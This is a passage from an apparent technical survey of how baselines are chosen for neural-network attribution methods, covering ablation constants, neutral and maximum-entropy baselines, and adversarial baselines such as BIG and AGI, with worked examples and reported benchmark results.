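Each medium-sized coalition has less weight than a very small or very large one, but there are more of them, so for any one feature, every size from 0 to n − 1 has the same total weight. The paper's algorithm instead picks each size in proportion to the weight of a single coalition of that size. With 12 features, about 89% of its baselines would be either the default or the input with one feature missing, compared with 17% if every size were equally likely.

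Liu and colleagues tested SIG on small maze games with 12 or 20 possible moves, where they could compute exact Shapley values. SIG ranked the moves more accurately than IG with a random, zero or mean baseline. But on 500 photographs, removing the pixels SIG ranked highest had about the same effect as removing those IG ranked highest with a zero or mean baseline. SIG also needs a default value, and setting some patches of a photograph to that value can cause the missingness bias described earlier.

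### Replacing activations inside a network

Researchers also have to choose a baseline when they ablate a component of a network, which means replacing its activation and observing how the output changes. They commonly replace the activation with zero, its mean, or the component's activation on another randomly chosen input (resampling).

IG between layers also needs a baseline activation. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, considers zero and the dataset mean but finds no principled way to choose between them. One difficulty with the mean is that a layer's output at its mean input can differ from its mean output. If a ReLU receives −1 and 1 equally often, its mean input is 0 and its output at 0 is 0, but its mean output is 0.5. Attributions that use each layer's own mean as the baseline therefore don't add up from one layer to the next.

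*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows how far a replacement activation can overshoot. It uses pairs of inputs, one true and one false, and places the activation on a scale λ that is 1 at the current input's value, −1 at the other input's value and 0 halfway between. If those values are 5 and 3, respectively, zero ablation gives λ = −4, far beyond the other input's value. Mean ablation can also overshoot, and it reached an absolute λ of 5.1 in the paper's data. Setting a component to zero or to a mean can therefore make it send a strong signal of its own.

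Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or in a way it never treated any training input. To keep spoofing small, they replace the component A with the constant that does the least harm on average:

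$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

M(X) is the model's normal prediction, $M_A(X, a)$ is its prediction with A set to a, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much they differ. If A is replaced with a random value that ignores the input, the expected loss is an average over the values it might take. That average can't be lower than the minimum, which a* achieves, so replacing A with zero, its mean or a resampled value can't give a lower expected loss than a*. In practice, a* is estimated by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent.

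They tested this on GPT-2-small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling ablation. The proof shows that these figures can't exceed 100%, but they are low enough to suggest that spoofing accounts for most of the harm that the usual replacements do.

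A comparison with prompts in which only the names had changed provides more independent evidence. These prompts keep most of the context intact, so they should cause little spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was the closest to the ranking from these prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for resampling, 0.82 for the mean and 0.59 for zero.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding the parts of a model that perform a task, also uses optimal ablation, but it minimises the loss on the task instead of the difference from the model's normal predictions. With either target, optimal ablation, like the mean baseline, misses components that have the same activation on every input in the task. The best constant for such a component is that activation, so the component appears unimportant even if the model would fail without it.

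Optimal ablation uses the value that best preserves the model's predictions across many inputs. This is nearly the opposite of searching for an input with low confidence, which tries to reduce the confidence in one class for a single input. In the flatworm example, the score was t − g, where t measured worm-like texture and g measured grid lines. If none of the photographs contains a grid, the optimal constant for g is 0, which leaves the score unchanged. A search for low confidence would make g as large as possible, and the resulting fall in confidence is spoofing by Li and Janson's definition.

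## Searching for an input on which the model is undecided

An input chosen to lower the model's confidence in one class often raises its confidence in another. Several researchers have therefore searched for a neutral baseline, an input on which the model favours no class, as Mamalakis and colleagues suggested for classifiers.

### Neutrality and low confidence

With two classes, a neutral input lies on the decision boundary, where the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is 0 there. With C classes, the usual measure of indecision is the entropy of the output probabilities,

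$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c .$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1 and reaches its maximum, ln C, when each of the C classes has a probability of 1/C. For ten classes, the maximum is 2.30. A tie between two classes at 0.5 each has an entropy of only 0.69, so an input can lie on the boundary between two classes and still be far from maximum entropy.

When a model has many classes, near-zero confidence in one class is a weaker condition than neutrality. A neutral model with 1,000 classes gives "flatworm" a probability of 0.001, which meets the 2017 paper's criterion of a near-zero score. A model that confidently predicts "crossword puzzle" also meets it. With two classes, the two conditions conflict, because near-zero confidence in one class means near-certainty about the other. If a model gives a scan a 0.95 probability of "tumour", a baseline with zero confidence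 leaves 0.95 to divide among the pixels, and a neutral baseline leaves 0.45.

In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) argues that a class score is a poor measure of how much information an image contains. Using 1,000 steps of gradient descent to lower one class's score in a network trained on handwritten digits, Tan found many images that scored lower than the supposedly empty images normally used as baselines. If the score measured information, those images would contain less information than an empty image, which is impossible. Entropy avoids this problem because it has a maximum that no input can exceed.

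### One condition and many neutral inputs

Suppose a model's logit is $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ and the input is (1, 1), where the logit is 2. Every point on the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$ is neutral. From the neutral point (5/3, 0), IG gives

$$3\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{3}\right) = -2 \quad\text{and}\quad 4(1 - 0) = 4,$$

whereas from (0, 5/4) it gives 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, as completeness requires, but they disagree about which feature counted against the prediction.

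The choice is far wider for images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and requiring a uniform output over 1,000 classes sets only 999 conditions on them. That typically leaves more than 149,000 directions in which the image can change while the output stays uniform. Any search for a neutral baseline therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the neutral inputs, even if that rule is only the choice of where to start.

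### Choosing a point on the decision boundary

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, begin with the decision that the model supports. They define the neutrality value α as the output at which the user's choice changes. A bank that rejects applicants with a predicted default risk above 0.2 would set α to 0.2, not 0.5. To choose among the inputs with that output, they require a "fair" baseline, in which every feature sits at the same quantile p of its own distribution. Features with negative coefficients sit at 1 − p instead, so that raising p never lowers the output:

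$$x_j^p = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } \theta_j > 0 \\ C_j^{-1}(1 - p) & \text{if } \theta_j \le 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the feature's coefficient, and $C_j^{-1}$ turns a quantile into a value of the feature.

The search starts at p = 0, where the output is lowest, and raises p in small steps until the output is close enough to α. For a single-layer network, a solution is guaranteed to exist if the activation function is continuous and monotonic (it never changes direction) and each feature's cumulative distribution is continuous and one-to-one. The output then moves from its lowest to its highest value without jumps, so it must pass through α. A yes/no feature does not meet the condition on the cumulative distribution because it has only two values.

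In the example, suppose both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Quantile p corresponds to the value 2p, the logit is 14p − 5, and the neutral quantile is about 0.36. The baseline is (0.71, 0.71) and the attributions are 0.86 and 1.14. If $x_2$ ranged from 0 to 4 instead, the baseline would be (0.45, 0.91) and the attributions 1.64 and 0.36. Which feature ranks higher can therefore change with the population, even if the model and the input stay the same.

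Networks with hidden layers need a more elaborate procedure. Izzo and colleagues copy neurons until each one feeds only one neuron in the next layer, then apply the search backwards from the output. With two hidden layers of 10 neurons and one output, this produces 100 baselines, one for each copy of a first-layer neuron. The expanded network takes all 100 together as input, so the original network may not be neutral on any one of them. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

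Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic data sets with five independent features each, and on credit-card records with 23 features. They removed features step by step and measured the size of the logit. Only the neutral baseline brought it steadily down to zero on all the data, though it had to end at zero because a neutral baseline has a logit of zero by definition. ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, was a more independent test. Averaging over baselines drawn from the data did best on the synthetic sets, and the neutral baseline did best on a small, balanced sample of the credit-card records. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two rank features about equally well.

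Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, objects that a single neutral point may lie far from the data. In the paper's example, $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, both features follow a standard normal distribution, and the neutral output is the average, 2. The chosen neutral point has $x_2 \approx 1.62$, which only about 5% of observations exceed. With this point as the baseline, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$, averaged over the population, are 1.68 and −1.62. They are 0.62 and −0.56 when the baseline is a set of about 100 observed inputs with near-neutral outputs.

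The comparison is a little unfair to Izzo and colleagues, because their guarantee requires a monotonic function and this one falls and then rises with $x_1$. Setting both features to the same quantile gives two neutral points here. The other is (−0.62, −0.62), which is well inside the data and reverses the signs of the average attributions. Deep networks are rarely monotonic, however, so the same ambiguity could arise in practice. Hentschel adds that with more than two classes, neutrality involves several conditions, which a search over one number, p, can't generally satisfy.

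A newer method searches the decision boundary without taking the network apart. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, call it Informed Baseline Search. It works as follows for two classes:

1. Start from a sample b and compute the model's output F(b), the probability of class 1.
2. If the output favours class 1, draw a random reference sample from class 0, and vice versa.
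3. Move b towards the reference by the fraction $|F(b) - 0.5|\,\gamma^k$ of the distance, where k is the number of steps so far and γ is at most 1.
4. Repeat with a new reference until the output is 0.5, within a set tolerance.

If the first output is 0.9, the sample moves 40% of the way to its first reference. The steps get shorter near the boundary. Drawing the references from real data steers the search towards regions where the model had training examples. A γ below 1 stops the search from jumping back and forth forever.

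Morasso and colleagues point out that a continuous model must have a boundary point between any two samples on opposite sides, and that the first factor in the step size is zero only at an output of 0.5. This doesn't quite prove that the search reaches the boundary. With γ = 0.5 and a single reference, for example, the steps cover at most 71% of the distance to the reference, so the search stalls if the boundary is farther away. Users can detect this by checking the final output.

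Morasso and colleagues search repeatedly for boundary points and choose the one nearest to the input. They warn that the path from a distant boundary point may cross the boundary again, which mixes gradients from different parts of the boundary. If the boundary is straight, the line from the nearest point to the input is parallel to the gradient, so no feature gets a negative score for the predicted class. They consider this an advantage because users can then interpret the signs of the scores unambiguously.

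For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, the attribution from the nearest boundary point is

$$\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}\, f(x).$$

The features' shares of the total are then the same for every input. In the example they are always 36% and 64%, even for an input where one feature counts strongly against the prediction. The shares also depend on the units. Recording $x_2$ in units a tenth the size would cut its coefficient from 4 to 0.4, and its share from 64% to 2%.

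| Rule for the neutral baseline | Baseline | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $x_2$ to 0 | (1.67, 0) | −2 | 4 |
| Set $x_1$ to 0 | (0, 1.25) | 3 | −1 |
| Equal quantiles, both features spread over 0 to 2 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Nearest boundary point | (0.76, 0.68) | 0.72 | 1.28 |

Morasso and colleagues' experiments mostly show that the search finds the boundary. They used four synthetic data sets, ranging from 2 features to simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of them informative. The networks classified 97.9% to 99.5% of the samples correctly. On the two-feature sets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, which computes it exactly in two dimensions. The nearest baselines gave only positive attributions, while distant ones gave mixed signs, but this largely follows from the geometry. The experiments didn't compare the attributions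 with known correct values.

### Maximum entropy for the whole model

Tan's baseline is the input with the highest output entropy,

$$x' = \arg\max_x\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(z(x))\big),$$

where z(x) is the list of logits and softmax turns them into probabilities. The search uses gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. Because the target doesn't depend on the image being explained, one search per model is enough. In a simpler version, all pixels have the same value, so the search only has to find one number.

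Tan first used small artificial tables in which the relevant features were known. IG came closest to the correct attributions when the baseline value was near the point of maximum entropy. For handwritten digits the correct attributions are unknown, so Tan combined 17 attribution methods, weighted by their results on a removal test, and looked for the single-value baseline whose attributions best matched the combined ones. On two networks, this baseline was almost the same as the value of maximum entropy. That value was near zero, which may be why the all-zero baseline often works.

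To rule out a simple preference for zero, Tan repeated the experiment on two networks whose entropy peaked elsewhere. One came from adding a constant to every pixel and adjusting the first layer to compensate. The best baselines shifted towards the new peaks but didn't match them perfectly. This is better evidence than the first result, but it still relies on the combined methods as a stand-in for the truth.

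Tan then compared baselines by replacing the pixels that had positive attributions and measuring the change in output entropy. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

| Baseline for IG | Fully connected network, digits | Convolutional network, digits | ResNet-18, small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
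| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, separate pixels | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Random attributions, no baseline | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

The version with separate pixels clearly outperformed the other baselines on only one network. On the convolutional network it did worse than the zero baseline, and on ResNet-18 it did about as well as Gaussian noise. The test also took its replacement pixels from the maximum-entropy baseline, which could favour attributions computed from that baseline. Even with this possible advantage, the results give no strong reason to prefer maximum entropy to simpler choices on the larger network.

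### Training a model to be undecided

A developer can choose the baseline first and train the model to be neutral on it, instead of searching for a neutral input. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) trained networks this way to predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. Their baseline was an empty molecule, with all atom and atom-pair features set to zero.

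Each training batch had 99 examples: 33 real molecules, 33 empty ones labelled as binding and 33 empty ones labelled as not binding. If the network gives the empty molecule a probability q, its average loss on those contradictory labels is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - q),$$

which is lowest at q = 0.5. The trained networks did output 0.5 for the empty molecule.

The researchers had labelled the real molecules using 16 rules of their own, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl", so they knew which atoms should matter. They measured how well IG ranked those atoms above the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On graph convolution networks, IG scored 0.97 to 1.0 for single-fragment rules. It scored only 0.70 for a rule requiring a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring, although the network classified new molecules almost perfectly.

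McCloskey and colleagues suspected that the errors were in the networks rather than in the attributions. In one molecule, IG had highlighted atoms irrelevant to the rule. When they made a small change around those atoms, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell from 0.97 to 0.20. They found at least one such failure for every rule with a low attribution score, so IG with this baseline had revealed real errors in the networks.

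These results don't show how much the neutral output contributed, because they include no comparison with an untreated baseline. The method also requires control over training and fills two-thirds of every batch with empty molecules. It teaches the network what to output at the end of the path, but the points in between, where every atom is partly present, remain unlike anything in the training data.

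### Averaging over neutral inputs

In 2026, two methods stopped looking for one particular neutral input. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, averages IG over real inputs with neutral outputs:

$$A_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X_0) \,\big|\, f(X_0) = f_0\big].$$

The neutral output $f_0$ is the base rate, meaning the average outcome in regression or the class frequencies in classification. This is the best constant prediction without information about the individual case.

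Few inputs have exactly the neutral output $f_0$, so the method gives each training input a weight of $\exp(-r^2/2\tau^2)$, where $r$ is the difference between its output and $f_0$. Hentschel sets $\tau$ to a low percentile of these differences, such as the fifth. A small adjustment to the weights then makes the average output exactly neutral. The weights depend only on the outputs, so the user doesn't need a model of how the features are distributed.

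The baselines in expected gradients can have the same average output, but many of their individual outputs are far above or below neutral. For $f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, the average attributions are both 0 with expected gradients, compared with 0.44 and −0.44 with Hentschel's method, because inputs with an output of 2 tend to have a higher $x_2$ than the population. The scores from Hentschel's method also had about a quarter of the variance between baselines. The Shapley version selects about 100 observations by a fixed rule, so its result is repeatable, but a sample this small can still give a result that differs from the population value.

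On real data, the choice of baseline affected explanations of individual predictions more than it affected average importance. For a network that classifies small images of digits, the average importance of each pixel correlated at 0.989 between this method and expected gradients, but the most important pixel was the same in only 55% of images. For house prices in Ames, Iowa, the correlation was 0.996, and the most important feature differed for about a fifth of the houses. Explaining the predictions for 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds using only the most heavily weighted baselines and 18.7 seconds using expected gradients. Neither experiment tested which method's explanations were more accurate.

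Real inputs with neutral outputs can also be scarce. The digit network was 98.1% accurate, so it was presumably confident about most images. Yet the weights were spread over the equivalent of 341 of the 1,257 training images, which suggests that many of the baselines were neutral only on average. With ten classes, images that the network confidently classifies as different digits can cancel out, much as they do in expected gradients.

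### A reference made of probabilities

FRInGe, the method of Martino and Tschiatschek, sets the reference in the space of output distributions. The user specifies the output that counts as neutral, normally 1/C for every class, and the algorithm changes the input until the model's output approaches it. The method draws the path between the two outputs first. If p is the model's output for the photograph and q is the reference, the square roots of their probabilities are points on a sphere, separated by the angle

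$$\theta = \arccos \sum_c \sqrt{p_c q_c}.$$

The Fisher–Rao path is the shortest arc between the model's output for the photograph and an undecided output, where distance reflects how distinguishable two distributions are. The algorithm places evenly spaced points along this arc. Starting from the photograph, it adjusts the pixels so that the output follows these points in order, and it limits how much the output and the pixels may change at each step. It then adds up the gradients along the resulting path of images.

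Many images could produce each output on the arc, so the starting photograph and the rules for the steps determine the route. One of these rules favours smooth changes. Without it, the changes to the image were speckled, and the attributions did worse on most measures across all six ImageNet networks. The final image may not produce the uniform output. Completeness holds for the image that the algorithm reaches, apart from the usual step error, so users need to check how far that image's output is from neutral.

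Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods. On a version of the insertion test that also measures whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence, FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for IG. A method that integrates along increasingly blurred images did better than FRInGe on the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, perhaps because those tests also used blurring. These comparisons test FRInGe's path and smoothing together with its reference, so they can't show that a neutral reference caused the improvement.

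FRInGe-B, a variant that needs less computation, combines all the other classes into one. Its reference assigns a probability of 1/C to the explained class and 1 − 1/C to the rest combined, which for ImageNet is 0.001 and 0.999. An image that the model confidently assigns to another class can meet that condition, so the variant requires low confidence in the explained class but not indecision among all the classes. It still scored better than the full method on ordinary insertion and deletion for five of the six networks. Those tests track only the explained class, so indecision among the others may not improve the scores.

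### Uniform output or base rate

Measuring attributions from the uniform output and from the base rate can give opposite explanations. Suppose 1% of people have a disease and a model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of having it. Relative to the uniform output of 0.5, the attributions add up to −0.2, as if the patient's results were reassuring. Relative to the base rate of 0.01, they add up to 0.29, and the results are a reason for concern.

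The base rate represents "no information" better than a probability of 0.5 does. A doctor who knew nothing about the patient would say 1%, and a well-calibrated model should give the same probability for an uninformative input. A probability of 0.5 would require strong evidence about the patient. But Hentschel accepts that the decision boundary is the right reference for explaining why the model put a case in one class and not the other. In the worked example, if both features are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average logit is 2, the same as for the input (1, 1). The input therefore has a logit difference of 2 to explain relative to the boundary, and none relative to the average.

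The base rate and the uniform output both depend on choices made before anyone explains a prediction. The base rate depends on the population, so the same patient would get different attributions in a screening programme and a specialist clinic. It also depends on whether the user averages logits or probabilities. If half the inputs have a logit of 0 and half have a logit of 4, the average logit is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to a logit of 1.05. Hentschel's IG paper averages probabilities for classification, and the Shapley paper averages logits. The uniform output depends on the list of classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog among its 1,000 classes, so a model with a uniform output still gives "some kind of dog" a probability of over 10%. When the classes are equally common, as in many image benchmarks, the uniform output matches the base rate,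 so the choice between them doesn't matter.

For a decision with a real threshold, such as whether to grant a loan, the threshold is a sensible choice. For a diagnosis or a forecast, the base rate is usually easier to defend.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A model can be undecided because it has no evidence or because it has strong evidence on both sides. Suppose a classifier's logit is c − d, where c measures how much a picture looks like a cat and d how much it looks like a dog. The logit is 0 both for a picture of an empty field, where c = d = 0, and for a picture of a cat beside a dog, where c = d = 1. Now suppose we want to explain the prediction for a photograph of a cat, with c = 1 and d = 0. Using the empty field as the baseline gives the cat features an attribution of 1 and the dog features 0. Using the picture with both animals gives the cat features 0 and attributes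 the whole prediction to the absence of a dog. The output has the same entropy for both baselines, so a neutral output doesn't guarantee that a baseline is free from confounding.

The search for a maximum-entropy image also has no term that keeps the image realistic. Tan argues that the trained model has learned the distribution of the data, including the correlations between features. But a classifier is normally trained on images with a single correct label, so a uniform output is the right answer for few or none of its training examples. An image that produces a uniform output is therefore likely to be off-distribution, and the speckled changes in FRInGe without smoothing are consistent with this. The network's uniform output on such an image may be an accident, like its confident "crossword puzzle" prediction for the blacked-out flatworm.

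Searching among real inputs reduces this risk but makes conflicting evidence more likely. A digit that leaves an accurate network undecided is probably ambiguous, such as a badly written 4 that could also be a 9, rather than blank. Such a digit is a realistic baseline for explaining why the network chose 4 over 9 for another image, but any strokes the two images share will get little or no attribution.

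## Searching for an input that minimises the model's confidence

Indecision among all the classes is a strict condition. A simpler search ignores the other classes and lowers only the confidence in the class being explained. If a network gives a photograph x the label "elephant" with confidence $f_c(x)$, the baseline is

$$x' = \arg\min_{\|z - x\| \le \varepsilon} f_c(z),$$

the image with the lowest "elephant" confidence among all images within a distance ε of the photograph. Another version drops the limit and minimises $f_c(z) + \lambda\|z - x\|^2$, where λ sets the penalty for moving away. Without some restriction, the search could end at any of the countless images that have nothing to do with elephants. Choi and colleagues add that a path from a distant baseline can't show a smooth change from absent features to present ones.

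### Projected gradient descent

The usual procedure for a search with a distance limit is projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the input, or from a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of the confidence with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a short way in the opposite direction.
4. If the new image is farther than ε from the input, pull it back along the straight line between them until the distance is ε.
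5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the confidence falls below a threshold.
6. Run IG from the final image to the input.

Many programs raise the loss $-\ln f_c$ instead of lowering the confidence $f_c$. *MFABA* (Zhu, Chen et al., 2023) points out that the gradient of this loss is $-\nabla f_c / f_c$, so the image moves in the same direction either way.

It matters more whether the program tracks a logit or a probability. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, classes A, B and C have logits of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55, and a small change to the image turns these into 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. The network now predicts B instead of C, although the logit for C has gone up. With the changed image as the baseline, IG attributions for that logit would add up to −0.05. The probability of C also depends on the other logits and falls from 0.356 to 0.338, so IG on the probability gives a positive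 total.

### Low confidence and adversarial examples

If someone removes the elephant from a photograph, a good classifier's confidence in "elephant" should fall. Searching for an input that minimises confidence relies on the reverse inference, that low confidence is a sign that the elephant is gone. The search also directly targets the near-zero score that Sundararajan and colleagues asked for, which a black image has only if the network happens to give it one.

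However, confidence can fall for other reasons. The standard way to make an adversarial example is to search for a small change that destroys a network's prediction. Zhu and colleagues define a successful attack as one that changes the predicted class while keeping the image within ε of the original, almost the same condition as the one above. The 2017 paper warned against using a doctored image of a microscope as the baseline for an image of an elephant. Here the baseline is a doctored copy of the elephant photograph itself, and the whole animal may still be visible in it. In that case, $x - x'$ contains only the faint pattern that the search added, and IG divides the fall in confidence among the pixels of that pattern.

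Choi and colleagues measured how little an image has to change to lower a model's confidence. Their search matches the whole output of a partly unlearned model, but it uses the same kind of small, gradient-guided steps. On six networks, their baselines cut the confidence by 70% to 95%. The average perceptual distance from the original image was 0.025 or less, on a scale where 0 means that two images look identical. This suggests that the search did not remove the object.

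Such baselines may still be useful, because networks may rely on faint patterns that people don't notice, and a baseline without those patterns lacks something the network used. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) mentions earlier research on such "non-robust features", whose meaning can change with imperceptible changes to the data. An attribution could therefore be right about the network and still look like noise to a person. But the search can also lower the confidence by adding a faint pattern that favours another class, and the confidence alone doesn't show whether the search removed a pattern or added one.

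### The linear case

A linear model shows exactly what the search does. Let the logit be $w \cdot x + b$. The fastest way to lower it is to move directly against w, so the best baseline within a distance ε is

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The gradient is w everywhere, and IG gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i = \frac{\varepsilon\, w_i^2}{\|w\|}.$$

With w = (3, 4) and ε = 1, the length of w is 5 and the scores are 9/5 = 1.8 and 16/5 = 3.2. They add up to 5, which is how far the logit falls, so completeness holds.

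The scores do not depend on the input. They are (1.8, 3.2) at both (1, 1) and (−10, 10), whereas a baseline of zero would give −30 and 40 at the second point. They can never be negative, because each one contains a square. The scores therefore describe the model's coefficients rather than an individual prediction. Their shares of the total, 36% and 64%, are the same as those from the nearest point on the decision boundary, which lies in the same direction.

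A distance penalty doesn't help, because it gives $x' = x - w/(2\lambda)$, the same baseline as before with $\varepsilon = \|w\|/(2\lambda)$. The scores also depend on how distance is measured. If the user lets every feature change by at most ε, the search moves each one by the full amount and the scores become $\varepsilon|w_i|$, or (3, 4) in the example. The first feature's share rises from 36% to 43%, although the model and the input are the same.

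The flatworm example shows how the search causes confounding. The score was texture minus grid lines, t − g, and the photograph had t = 1 and g = 0. Removing texture and adding grid lines lower the score equally fast, so the search does both by the same amount. Half of the attribution therefore goes to grid lines that aren't in the photograph, whatever the value of ε. At ε = √2, the search reaches t = 0 and g = 1, which is the confounded baseline from the earlier example.

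### Small and large distances

Deep networks are not linear, but over a short enough distance most behave almost as if they were. For small ε, the scores are therefore close to

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{\varepsilon\, g_i^2}{\|g\|},$$

where g is the gradient at the input. The input matters again, because g varies from place to place. But IG now ranks the pixels by the size of their plain gradients, so saturation is a problem again. Evidence against the prediction also stays hidden, since the scores are still almost never negative.

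For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at x = 2, every baseline within ε = 0.5 of the input is on the flat part of the function, so the score is 0. With ε = 1.5, the best baseline is 0.5 and the score is 0.5, but a gradient search that starts at 2 can't move because the gradient there is zero. Real classifiers seldom have a gradient of exactly zero, so using a fixed step length is usually enough to get the search moving.

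A larger ε lets the baseline leave the flat region, but it also gives the search more room to build up evidence for another class, and the image may drift further from anything in the training data. The search can also get stuck in more places, so the result depends more on the starting point. IG needs more steps for the same accuracy. No single ε suits every network and image, so it would be sensible to check whether the ranking of the features stays the same when ε changes.

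In the boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) of Wang and colleagues, the baseline's distance from the input depends on the input. The baseline is the closest adversarial example, which is the nearest image that the model labels differently. Finding it exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no fast general method is known. Wang and colleagues instead ran three attacks and kept the closest result.

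Wang and colleagues tested BIG on 1,500 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. On a standard ResNet-50, 54% of BIG's attribution fell inside the box, compared with 50% for IG with a black baseline and 55% for SmoothGrad. Of the scores inside the box, 87% were positive for BIG, against 51% for IG. This larger gap is weak evidence for BIG because, as the linear case suggests, a baseline reached by moving against the gradient tends to make scores positive whether or not the pixels belong to the object. They also suspect that the choice of baseline explains part of the gap.

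The results were better on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, where BIG placed 74% of the attribution inside the box and IG 65%. The adversarial-example objection is also weaker for such a network, because small changes to an image don't change the predicted label. A search therefore has to alter the image more before the confidence falls sharply.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

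Some methods let the fall in confidence determine the path as well as its starting point. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, treat classification as telling the true class apart from each of the false ones. The class probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and

$$\nabla f_t = -\sum_{i \neq t} \nabla f_i .$$

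Here t is the true class. Anything that raises its probability must lower the others by the same total. Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) therefore explains a prediction by moving towards false classes, one at a time:

1. Pick a false class, such as "polecat" for a photograph of a koala.
2. Shift every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the confidence in "polecat".
3. Multiply each pixel's shift by the gradient of the confidence in "koala", and subtract the product from that pixel's score.
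4. Go back to step 2 until the network predicts "polecat" or the number of steps reaches a limit, such as 20.
5. Repeat for 20 randomly chosen false classes and add up the scores.

In the linear example with two classes, if the program tracks the logit, each step adds 0.15 to the first score and 0.20 to the second. The ratio of the scores is therefore 3 to 4 for every input, as it was when each feature had its own limit.

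For each false class, the scores add up to roughly the drop in the true class's confidence along the path. After step 5, they add up to the sum of 20 such drops. If each drop is 0.8, the total is 16, which can't be interpreted as a probability. Dividing by the number of classes would restore the scale.

Pan and colleagues chose a curved path because they wanted the shortest route in the network's learned feature space, and they argue that following the gradient traces a straight line in that space. This is only approximately true. A step along the gradient moves the features in the direction $JJ^{\top}w$, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and w holds the last layer's weights for the false class. This direction generally differs from w. Moving all pixels by the same amount bends the path further.

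"Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration" compares AGI with other methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, using insertion and deletion scores. Insertion adds the highest-scoring pixels to a blank image, and a higher score is better because it means the model's confidence rises quickly. Deletion removes those pixels from the original image, and a lower score is better because it means confidence falls quickly.

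| Method | Insertion, InceptionV3 | Insertion, ResNet-152 | Deletion, InceptionV3 | Deletion, ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.294 | 0.262 | 0.032 | 0.030 |
| Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.407 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 false class | 0.408 | 0.405 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 20 false classes | 0.561 | 0.503 | 0.048 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 classes did best on the insertion test and worst on the deletion test. Pan and colleagues give little weight to the deletion scores because they are all very small and because deleting pixels can itself have adversarial effects. The plain gradient came close to AGI on the insertion test with InceptionV3, as one would expect if the adversarial examples lie near the input.

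The results don't isolate the effect of the baseline. When Pan and colleagues kept the adversarial examples but integrated along straight lines, the heatmaps became more scattered, so at least part of AGI's advantage comes from its path. In later tests by Choi and colleagues, AGI's insertion score was higher than IG's on four of six networks, the same on one and lower on one. Wang and colleagues found that AGI put slightly less of the attribution inside the box than IG did on the standard ResNet-50 (48% against 50%). They also argue that AGI's curved path violates the symmetry axiom.

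AGI's scores for a single false class may be more useful than the total. For the koala photograph, comparison with "toilet tissue" highlighted only the animal, while comparison with "polecat" also highlighted the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because polecats don't live in trees. This is one selected picture, but it shows that a user can answer a specific question with an adversarial baseline by naming the alternative class.

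AGI is slow, taking about 15 seconds per image on a 2016 graphics card unless the program handles the false classes in parallel. Zhu and colleagues object that it may also search towards a class whose boundary is not the closest. Their method, MFABA, accepts any change of label and reuses the gradients from the search to compute the attributions. It usually needs only 3 to 10 steps.

### SIGMA

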